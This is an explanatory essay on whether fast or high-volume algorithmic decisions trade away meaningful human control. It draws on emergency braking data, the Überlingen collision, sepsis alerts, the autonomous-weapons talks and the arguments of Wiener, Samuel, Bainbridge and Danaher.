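# Fast Algorithmic Decisions, Human Control, and the Trade-off Between Speed and Other Values

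## What speed and control mean, and the argument in outline

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer programs to make decisions or prepare them for a person to approve. Programs buy and sell shares, brake cars, score loan applicants and pick out travellers for a search. They work faster than people and handle far more cases, which is largely why organisations use them. That speed and volume also make their decisions hard to check. The dispute is over whether people who benefit from the speed give up control in return and, if so, whether the exchange is a good one.

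"Speed" means two different things here. In share trading, for example, when a price moves, some offers at the old price stay open for an instant, and programs race to take them before their owners can withdraw them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races in the shares of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London market. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. No person takes part while the program is making the decision.

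Now suppose an official has one minute to review a file on which a program has already entered a recommendation, because several hundred other files are due the same day. It makes no difference to the official whether the program took a second or an hour, and the applicant would lose little if the decision came a day later. Some real officials have even less time. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, cites a 2014 figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that border guards have 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

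The trading program has a very short decision latency, the time a system takes to act on data after receiving them. The official's problem is decision volume, the number of decisions in a given period, which determines how long people can spend on each. Short latency and high volume often occur separately. An emergency brake has to act within a fraction of a second but may do so only once a year, while a benefits office has thousands of cases but could take a week over any one of them.

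### Kinds of control

Case-by-case review means that a person examines each decision and can change it before it takes effect. Advance control means that people decide beforehand what a system may do, within what limits and under what conditions. After-the-fact control means that people audit a decision after the system has carried it out, reverse it, compensate anyone it hurt, or correct the system.

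An organisation can use all of these at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, describes such an arrangement for attacks that develop too fast to consult a person. An accountable person approves a class of actions in advance, such as disconnecting a computer that is leaking data. The machine takes those actions at its own speed, and people audit them later. Any other action waits for approval or is unavailable to the machine. An action qualifies for the approved class if the organisation can undo it soon enough that a mistake would be tolerable.

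Much of the literature also sorts systems into "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but uses the phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or alter them. The easiest way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. If a manager is at lunch, a program that needs the manager's approval waits, while one that gives the manager thirty seconds to object carries out its suggestion when the time is up.

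Someone on the loop may watch decisions as they happen, read the logs once a week or set the limits before the system starts. Baum and Laux count all of these as being on the loop, so the phrase alone doesn't specify which kind of control a person has. A single car can combine several kinds of control. If it asks the driver to confirm each lane change, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The driver is on the loop for routes if the car picks its own route but can be overruled. Emergency braking is too fast for the driver to correct as it happens, so the driver can only adjust beforehand how readily the brakes respond.

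A place in the loop also doesn't guarantee that the person examines anything. Wagner calls a system "quasi-automated" if the human in it merely rubber-stamps the machine's output. The first of Wagner's seven criteria for identifying such a system is how little time the person has. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the loop metaphor itself, arguing that it confuses a feedback loop, in which information about results flows back into a system, with the process of making a decision.

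### When a person can still stop a decision

To stop a decision, a person has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. At some point the harm becomes impossible to undo, and the time between the decision and that point is its time to irreversibility. A person can stop the decision only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversibility

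Wagner collects studies from 2014 to 2017 which found that a person needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control of a car that has been driving itself, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost 280 metres in 10 seconds, so the driver is unlikely to be of much help if an obstacle is 100 metres away.

The inequality does not include decision latency. A program may refuse a loan in a tenth of a second, but if the applicant has a month before the house goes to another buyer, there is plenty of time to correct a mistake. Latency does matter when a system acts repeatedly. If someone needs five seconds to notice a fault and press stop, a program that acts once every millisecond will have acted 5,000 more times by then. The combined effect may be impossible to repair even if each act was trivial.

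The first term on the left is easy to overlook. An error in a benefits calculation may remain in the system until the person it hurts complains, and by then most of the available time has passed.

Meeting the condition is also only a minimum. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome, as well as time. Without these, even a reviewer with plenty of time can do no more than sign off on the decision.

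### How volume uses up the time for review

Suppose a program produces 10,000 decisions a day, and 20 reviewers each spend six hours a day checking them. That is 120 hours in total, or about 43 seconds per decision. In that time, a reviewer has to open the file, read it, form a view and record it.

If a proper review takes ten minutes, the same 10,000 cases take 100,000 minutes, and the organisation would need 278 reviewers instead of 20. With only 20, it can review 720 cases a day, or 7.2% of them. The other 9,280 either take effect without review or join a queue that grows by the same number the next day.

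Hiring more staff would solve this problem, but it would cost money. It would not help with the trading program, because adding reviewers does not make each review any faster.

The 43 seconds also constrain review no matter how long a decision stays reversible. A refusal that anyone could reverse for a month still gets 43 seconds of a reviewer's attention, because the next file is waiting. So a decision can meet the timing condition on paper, with weeks to spare, and fail it in practice because 43 seconds are too few to understand the case.

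### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The most common term for what is at stake, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's intervention. It goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. The UK government had promised that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 replied that the government needed to explain what that control consisted of, and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Under this standard, those who plan an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, an operator must start the attack by a positive action, and the people responsible must answer for the outcome.

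In that paper, Article 36, the organisation that introduced the phrase, made two points that bear directly on speed. It observed that somebody always sets the parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, but that setting them in advance is not sufficient control on its own. It also said that control stops being meaningful once a weapon is carrying out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration.

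According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), meaningful human control had become a central theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons by 2014. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were repeating the phrase without the words "over individual attacks". The shortened phrase could mean control over a whole weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack, and these are very different demands.

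The idea then spread well beyond weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a general definition with two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Wagner asked in 2019 whether people had meaningful agency in self-driving cars, border searches and the moderation of social media. Data protection authorities had already started using the word "meaningful". An EU advisory body wrote in 2017, in guidance that Wagner quotes, that oversight of an automated decision must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and *Humanwashing* quotes the UK's Information Commissioner saying something similar. These uses roughly share a demand for control in which people can understand what a system does, make it respond to their reasons, and answer for the result.

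In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They use one definition of oversight for both time-critical tasks, such as overseeing autonomous vehicles, and deliberative ones in medicine and the courts. The interventions they accept range from correcting a single output to redesigning the system, so a person who could not have stopped a particular decision may still be overseeing the system well.

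Diplomats have moved to other wording. The draft before the UN's expert group uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", though Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a bulletin on the talks, records that Austria and Belgium would have preferred stronger language with the word "meaningful". The International Committee of the Red Cross still asks for "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the two wordings as interchangeable and gives more weight to the substance, but states disagree about that too. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated that references to control "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments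 failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

### The argument

The dispute about fast decisions turns on an argument in five steps.

1. The benefits of algorithmic decisions depend on their speed.
2. At that speed, nobody can understand a decision and change it in time.
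3. Meaningful human control requires being able to do so.
4. So taking the benefits means giving up meaningful human control.
5. The benefits are worth it.

Step 4 follows from the first three steps. Step 5 is a separate value judgement, and anyone who accepts all five steps should conclude that people ought to give up the control.

"Speed" can mean low latency or high volume here. For the trading program, steps 1 and 2 are about latency, because the profit depends on microseconds and no person can act that fast. For the benefits office, they are about volume, because the saving comes from getting through 10,000 cases with a small staff. There, "nobody can" in step 2 means something closer to "nobody will pay for 258 more reviewers". The argument is coherent with either meaning, but someone who supports step 1 with the value of low latency and step 2 with the shortage of reviewers has not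 established step 4 for any system.

Defenders of speed base their case on steps 1 and 5. They can accept the losses described in steps 2 to 4 in exchange for speed, or hope that a step other than 1 or 5 is wrong.

Others insist on steps 2 to 4, and so deny that people can have both speed and control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave this kind of warning in 1960. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the related point that the more capable an automated system is, the harder it becomes for a person to intervene reliably. This position is compatible with either answer to step 5, although people who give the warning usually doubt that the benefits are worth it.

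People who think deliberation and other values can outrank efficiency deny step 5. They draw partly on the philosopher Daniel Susser, who treats the time a decision takes as an ethical matter in itself. They can also deny step 1 for decisions where little is lost by waiting.

Some people dispute step 3, arguing that limits set before a fast system acts and correction afterwards can amount to meaningful control, even when no one could have stopped the particular decision. Article 36 took the opposite view when it asked for control over each attack.

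None of these views requires denying step 2 in every case. Step 2 is a factual claim, and its truth depends on how soon the harm becomes irreversible and how many reviewers there are. It holds for an emergency brake, but it may well fail for an official who has ten minutes per file and a month before the harm becomes irreversible.

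## The case for speed: some benefits arrive only if decisions are fast

People who defend fast algorithmic decisions start from the harm done by waiting. A person needs time to check a decision, and the delay harms someone, such as a driver whose car has not yet braked or a family whose benefit claim is in a queue. On this view, a check is worth having only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the wait. When a car is about to hit something, the wait itself causes the harm, so no check could justify it.

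The pressure to decide fast can come from a physical deadline, from a rival, or from a backlog or tight budget. A car at a given speed needs a certain distance to stop, and no agreement will change that. A deadline set by a rival would move if the rival slowed down. Share dealers, for example, have to update their prices quickly because faster traders will otherwise profit from the old ones, and defenders of fast trading say this competition makes shares cheaper to buy and sell. With a backlog, any single case could wait, but the organisation has more cases than its staff can handle, and more money would relieve the pressure.

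### Emergency braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and the car 25 metres ahead has stopped. With hard braking (7 metres per second squared), the moving car needs about 14 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 21 metres before the brakes come on, and hits the other car at about 42 kilometres an hour. A program that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops 7 metres short of the other car. The program avoids the crash because it starts braking 1.2 seconds sooner, even if it is no better than the driver at judging what to do.

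The largest studies of automatic emergency braking come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator pool their data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49.1% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8% for those with a serious or fatal one. Newer systems did better, with an overall reduction of 51.6% for cars from 2021 to 2023, compared with 45.5% for cars from 2015 to 2017.

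The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they used the number of times another vehicle hit it from behind as a stand-in for distance. Emergency braking should have little effect on that number. Suppose that for every 100 times they are hit from behind, cars without the system strike others 100 times and cars with it strike others 51 times. The system has then cut these crashes by 49%. The analysis also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the weather. A separate PARTS study used real mileage and found a 50% reduction, according to the regulator's summary of the research, NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. The crash data don't show whether drivers had left the system switched on.

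These figures cover one type of crash. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that cars with emergency braking had 13% fewer property damage claims overall. In the PARTS study, automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5%, so a fast reaction is not enough by itself. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) also found that cars with emergency braking were overrepresented among cars that rear-ended another on curves, on wintry roads or with older drivers at the wheel. This suggests where the systems may be weaker, though it doesn't measure their effectiveness.

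In May 2024 the US regulator set performance standards for emergency braking and gave carmakers until September 2029 to meet them. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have made it uncertain whether and when the rule will take effect.

### A system that acts when the pilot can't

Fighter pilots sometimes pass out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a review of US Air Force accident data that Pete Mapes, a physician and pilot, began in 2003. Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

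The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only gave warnings, so they could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

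Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the engineers decided when the system should take over. The engineers ranked three requirements, from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Test pilots then flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated how anxious they had felt. From these tests, the engineers identified the latest point at which a pilot would normally act. The short gap between that point and the last moment when a recovery can still succeed is called the "nuisance budget". The system is meant to act within this gap, when any pilot who was able to pull up would already have done so.

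In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. The instructor, in another aircraft, kept calling "recover" over the radio while the student's jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. According to the student's account in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student woke to the instructor's voice, saw the ground and pulled up, but the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had already begun the recovery. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*.

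Pilots can switch the system off, but they can't fully override it during a recovery. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer quoted by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, said that in tests a 0.3-second override had led to the loss of hundreds of feet of altitude. The engineers therefore locked pilots out of roll and yaw while the system is flying but let them pull up harder, knowingly giving up some pilot control for more protection.

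### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo plane with a crew of two were at the same height on crossing paths over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS only advises the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre themselves.

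The controller in charge of both aircraft was alone and working at two workstations. A system that would have alerted him about two minutes before the collision was off for maintenance, and he noticed the danger late. According to an early statement by the investigators, reported by the journalist David Learmount, he ordered the Russian crew to descend 44 seconds before the collision. Within seconds, TCAS advised the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed the advice, but the Russian crew kept following the controller, who repeated his order without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, 52 of them children.

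The official inquiry into the Überlingen collision, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gave two immediate causes, quoted in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Air traffic control did not notice the conflict in time, and the Russian crew continued to descend after TCAS had advised them to climb. Defenders of speed can fairly cite this against a rule that a person should always make the final decision, since everyone would have lived if both crews had followed TCAS.

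However, the controller had worse information than the machine. He even told the Russian crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. The accident therefore suggests that someone has to settle in advance which instruction pilots should follow, because there is no time to decide in the cockpit. It isn't evidence that people judge badly when they know as much as the system does. The inquiry found the procedures for using TCAS ambiguous. FlightGlobal reports that it also said the design of TCAS allows for only one response to its advice, which is to follow it. Yet in a survey from the early 1990s, pilots reported deliberately departing from its commands in about a quarter of cases.

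### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. TREWS, a machine-learning program, monitors hospital records and alerts staff to patients who may have it. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) examined its use in five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the program had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, their risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if nobody did.

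The benefit was associated with a person reviewing the alert and agreeing with it. It is uncertain how much of the difference the alert caused, because prompt confirmation was not randomly assigned. Clinicians may confirm an alert faster when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway.

Later studies have strengthened the case for alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a different program. Deaths in hospital among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomised trial with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. Mortality was 15% lower in relative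 terms when staff could see the alerts, which used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness. This trial provides the best evidence of the three studies. In all three, clinicians still decided on the treatment.

### Attacks on computer networks

In network defence, attackers set the deadline, and they have no reason to agree to slow down and can automate too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on software security, accepts that defenders gain a lot from automation. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, programs working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws and repaired 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

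An attacker who finds such a flaw first can use it until someone repairs it, so finding flaws sooner is valuable. But the contest tested preparation for attacks, so it gives little reason to install a repair on a hospital's network before anyone has looked at it. The argument for letting the machine act alone is much stronger once an attack is under way, because nobody can recall stolen data, while reconnecting a computer that the machine cut off by mistake may take a few minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats time pressure as only one of five criteria for autonomy, along with how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse the action, whether they can verify it, and how exposed it is to manipulation by an adversary.

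### Delay as an injustice

Legal systems treat delay as a wrong in itself. The US Constitution gives people accused of crimes the right to a speedy trial, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires a hearing within a reasonable time. In *Barker v. Wingo* (1972), the US Supreme Court said that the right to a speedy trial protects defendants from long detention before trial, from anxiety, and from damage to their defence as witnesses die or forget. Because of this loss of evidence, a late decision may also be less accurate.

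In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) reports Elizabeth Cohen's broader argument that the way a state treats people's time is central to justice. Rights and liberties are of little use to people who have no time to exercise them. An asylum seeker who waits two years for an answer cannot plan during that time, and in many countries cannot work for much of it. Someone who eventually wins a disability benefit may get the missed payments back, but not the flat they lost while waiting. Delay, like a wrong decision, can do irreversible harm, which is easy to forget when people count only wrong decisions as mistakes.

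The office from the previous section receives 10,000 cases a day and has enough staff to review 720 of them properly. If it decides nothing without a proper review, it will have 464,000 files waiting after 50 working days. Clearing them would take another 644 working days, even if no new ones arrived. A defender of speed would say that the people in the queue also deserve consideration, and that a program with a modest error rate may serve them better than a long wait.

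This is a good argument against long queues but a weaker one for brief decisions, because the right to a speedy trial includes the right to a trial, which a verdict after a two-minute hearing would not satisfy. Susser, who reports Cohen's view, rejects the assumption that speed is neutral or automatically good, though he doesn't think it is always bad.

### How often can the final decision wait?

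A machine can quickly supply information, prepare a decision, or make the final decision itself. Only the last takes the decision away from people, so it matters how much of the benefit of speed depends on letting the machine decide.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) found that a collision warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16%, while a warning with automatic braking reduced them by 49%. By this rough measure, about a third of the benefit came from warning the driver sooner, and the rest required the car to brake by itself. In the 2025 study, lane departure warnings had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left the road, but adding automatic steering reduced them by 5.3%.

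Defenders of speed are right that the machine has to act when harm is seconds away, as with emergency braking, the unconscious pilot and probably the computer that is leaking data. That doesn't justify automating everything around an emergency. Axios reports that US investigators blamed two fatal crashes partly on drivers who relied too much on Ford's hands-free driving system, which also takes over ordinary driving. At Überlingen the crews had time to carry out an instruction but not to debate it, so they needed fast advice from the machine and a clear rule.

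Sepsis patients still seemed to benefit when a clinician took up to three hours to confirm an alert. The machine had to detect sepsis quickly, which people on a busy ward are bad at, but the final decision could wait for a doctor.

Backlogs are harder to classify. Each decision can wait, and a program can shorten the queue by collecting documents and summarising the file. It could also approve clear cases at once and leave refusals to officials, since a mistaken refusal usually does the applicant more harm. But if this preparation cut a proper review from ten minutes to four, the 20 reviewers could still handle only 1,800 cases a day, up from 720, leaving 8,200 of the 10,000 unreviewed. Reviewing them all in a day would take 112 people, compared with 278 without the preparation. The office would then have to let the program decide alone only if no one would pay for 92 more reviewers.

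## The case that automation at speed gives up control

People who say that fast automation means giving up control may be making any of three claims. The first is that control is impossible, because no amount of money or effort would let a person intervene in time. The second is that a person could intervene, but only if the organisation spent more, accepted worse results or slowed the machine down. The third is that people tend to give up control they could reasonably keep.

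A driver can't review the decision of an automatic brake that reacts in 0.3 seconds, so human control over that decision is impossible. A benefits office could review every case properly if it hired enough people, so control there is possible but expensive. An official who has ten minutes to review a file but approves it after ten seconds has given up control they could have exercised.

Step 2 of the argument is that it is impossible for anyone to understand a fast decision and change it in time. Evidence that control is expensive, or that people neglect it, supports only weaker claims. Those claims may still matter more in practice, because far more decisions resemble the benefits office example than the emergency brake example.

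### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) begins by rejecting the belief that a machine produces only what people put into it, and that they can therefore interfere with it whenever they like. He grants that people may eventually understand every part of a machine's behaviour, but says this could take longer than the machine needs to do its work, perhaps generations longer.

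Wiener's argument applies even to machines that are no more intelligent than their operators. Over a limited range of tasks, machines already act much faster than people, so an operator may work out what a machine did only long after it has finished. People can still criticise the machine in theory, but the criticism comes too late to be of use. Wiener gives the example of a car, which may run into a wall before the driver can react and stop it. He concludes that human understanding has to develop as fast as the machine's performance to prevent disasters.

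That driver knows what to do but runs out of time. Wiener thought that a lack of information could be just as dangerous. He compared it to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. Similarly, an operator can have a working off switch but not know when to use it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner, who doesn't learn that production should have stopped until six months later, when there is a mountain of unsalable bottles.

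Suppose the factory makes 50,000 bottles a day and customers buy 40,000. After 180 days the owner has 1.8 million bottles too many, though a telephone call could have stopped production on any day. The factory fails because the owner takes too long to notice the problem, whereas the car crashes because deciding and acting take too long. With a weekly stock count, the owner would have noticed in time. The bottle factory is therefore poor evidence that speed makes control impossible, and better evidence that people start machines without arranging to monitor them.

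Machines that learn are harder to control. Wiener's main example was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It scored possible moves by factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and it periodically reviewed past games to find which weighting of these factors went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer, who had written the procedure for adjusting the weights but had not chosen the weights themselves. Wiener argued that with such methods, designers and operators lose an effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions, and so lose much of their chance to foresee unwanted consequences while they can still intervene.

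He also argued more generally that two controllers working on very different time scales do not work well together, whichever is faster. In his other example, the human is the faster one. Science develops so slowly that individual scientists see only a small part of it and can only partly judge whether it serves their ends. If the mismatch is the problem, slowing the machine or having it pause at points where a person can catch up would reduce it, as would making people faster.

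### Choosing the purpose beforehand

Wiener's warning applies only to machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. People who use such a machine, he concludes, had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The warning doesn't apply to a machine that people can follow as it works, a fast one whose actions they can undo, or the bottle factory.

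Where it does hold, Wiener concedes that nobody will correct the individual decision. But he advises people to choose the machine's purpose carefully, which implies that they still have some control earlier, when they decide what the machine is for.

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener describes how people normally get what they want by comparing partial results with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has reached its goal, its designers have to foresee every step instead of dealing with difficulties as they arise. Failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, help only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. Wiener thought machines could help people, but "at the cost of supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". On this view, keeping control is demanding, and designers have to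 do most of the work before the system starts.

His favourite illustration was *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple wish on a magic paw for £200 and receive that sum from their son's employer after factory machinery kills him. The paw does what the couple ask, but they left out a condition so obvious that they didn't think to state it.

People can avoid this trap when the machine's purpose is narrow and they can test it safely, as was true for the engineers who built the ground collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft. Neither condition holds in Wiener's worst case. He expected somebody to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Since nobody has fought a war in which both sides used such weapons, the designers would have to train the machine on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from the country's real goals, the machine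 could follow a strategy that won the game but destroyed the country.

When control over a fast system is impossible, the reason may be an earlier choice of equipment rather than the physical task. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes the change from bombers to ballistic missiles. A president who had sent bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. With missiles, the president had only a few minutes to decide, and control after launch was impossible only because governments had built missiles that nobody could recall.

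Wiener preferred to keep people in the middle of a process where the task allowed it. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he suggests that a translation program should offer several versions of each sentence for an expert to choose from, and that a medical program should pick out relevant facts without completing the diagnosis. People keep control under this arrangement because nothing irrevocable happens before a person has looked.

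### Samuel's reply

Samuel, whose program was Wiener's best example, published a reply in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its central passage. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

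This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machines have wills of their own, and Wiener had invited it. He had written that the dominance of machines over people was coming nearer, and had compared machines to clever Greek slaves who must often have steered their Roman masters. But the passage does not address his point about time. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what the owner asked for, as the monkey's paw does to the couple. Wiener could accept that machines do only what people have instructed them to do, because the danger he describes comes from machines following instructions literally.

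The "subsidiary intentions" bring back the problem of time. Suppose a program takes a millisecond to derive a new instruction from its programmer's rules, and the programmer would need a week to derive it by hand. In Samuel's sense the instruction is the programmer's own, but the programmer still finds out about it a week late. Samuel's checkers program is a small example of the same gap, since he wrote the rules by which it learned but could not foresee the play that beat him.

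A year later, in the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener questioned a related reassurance, without naming Samuel. He had often heard that learning machines bring no new dangers because people can turn them off. He replied that people would first have to know that the danger point had come, and that having built the machine doesn't guarantee that they will. He added that the speed of digital machines makes it harder to notice signs of danger and think them through.

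Samuel's position is stronger on blame. If every harmful result comes from an instruction, the fault and the remedy both lie with people. He never changed his mind about this. In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", and in a draft he accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet Wiener also blamed people. He told an interviewer, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), that if people let machines outsmart them it would be suicide and not assassination. He and Samuel disagreed about how likely people were to get the instructions right, and to discover any mistakes in time. Samuel listed the computer's "million-fold increase in speed" over the brain among its advantages, but did not consider how that speed would affect people's ability to check its work.

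### The person who has to take over

Wiener argued mostly from hypothetical cases, whereas the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at people who already supervised automatic machinery in industrial plants and cockpits. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to do without one, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

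Operators lose their skills when they don't use them, so someone who once ran a plant well may be effectively a beginner after a long spell of monitoring the automation. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm has very little information to act on.

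Automatic control can also hide a fault during the time when someone might have noticed it. Suppose a tank has a slowly growing leak, and the controller opens the inlet valve a little further every hour to make up for it. The level on the display stays the same until the valve is fully open. Then the level starts to drop, and the operator learns of the problem only when the controller can no longer compensate.

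Bainbridge thought that checking a machine's decisions as it makes them was "an impossible task" for the operator. A computer that follows fully specified rules can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the managers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either. Lapses of attention, which later experiments on reviewers have measured, add to the difficulty.

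Still, much of Bainbridge's paper is about what operators could do with funding. They could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and practise emergency responses on a realistic simulator until they no longer had to think about them. That practice would give them more time when a failure was not too fast. If operators had to check the computer's decisions in detail, it would have to make them using methods and at a rate that people could follow, even if other methods were more efficient. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

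She concluded that people cannot check a fast computer step by step, and that keeping control of the whole plant takes a lot of effort. That effort may even grow as the automation improves, because operators of a system that rarely fails get almost no practice from their daily work and may need the most training.

Bainbridge also gives an anecdote that counts a little against the idea that people are eager to give up control. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. A worker who can run the plant knows they can take over successfully, while one who only watches has a very boring job with a lot of responsibility.

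### Decisions the public cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher asked how citizens are affected when public bodies rely on algorithms to process information and to make or guide decisions. He was concerned with legitimacy rather than privacy. In his view, people who have to obey a decision should be able to take part in making it and to understand the reasons for it. A program may make better decisions than officials would, but in a way that the people affected cannot understand.

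Danaher modelled this argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund accepted that some people may well know better than others, but argued that this alone does not give them the authority to rule. Danaher considered two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for example by having people review the results or by helping citizens understand them. He doubted that either would succeed, at least without risking other things people value about how a society makes decisions.

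Speed matters less to Danaher's argument than to Wiener's or Bainbridge's. If nobody could explain how a program reached its decision, Danaher's objection would hold even if the program had taken a year. Making more decisions worsens the problem because there are more to explain. On the whole, his paper supports the claim that keeping control means giving up other benefits, and he guesses, pessimistically, that societies will not find an acceptable way to do so.

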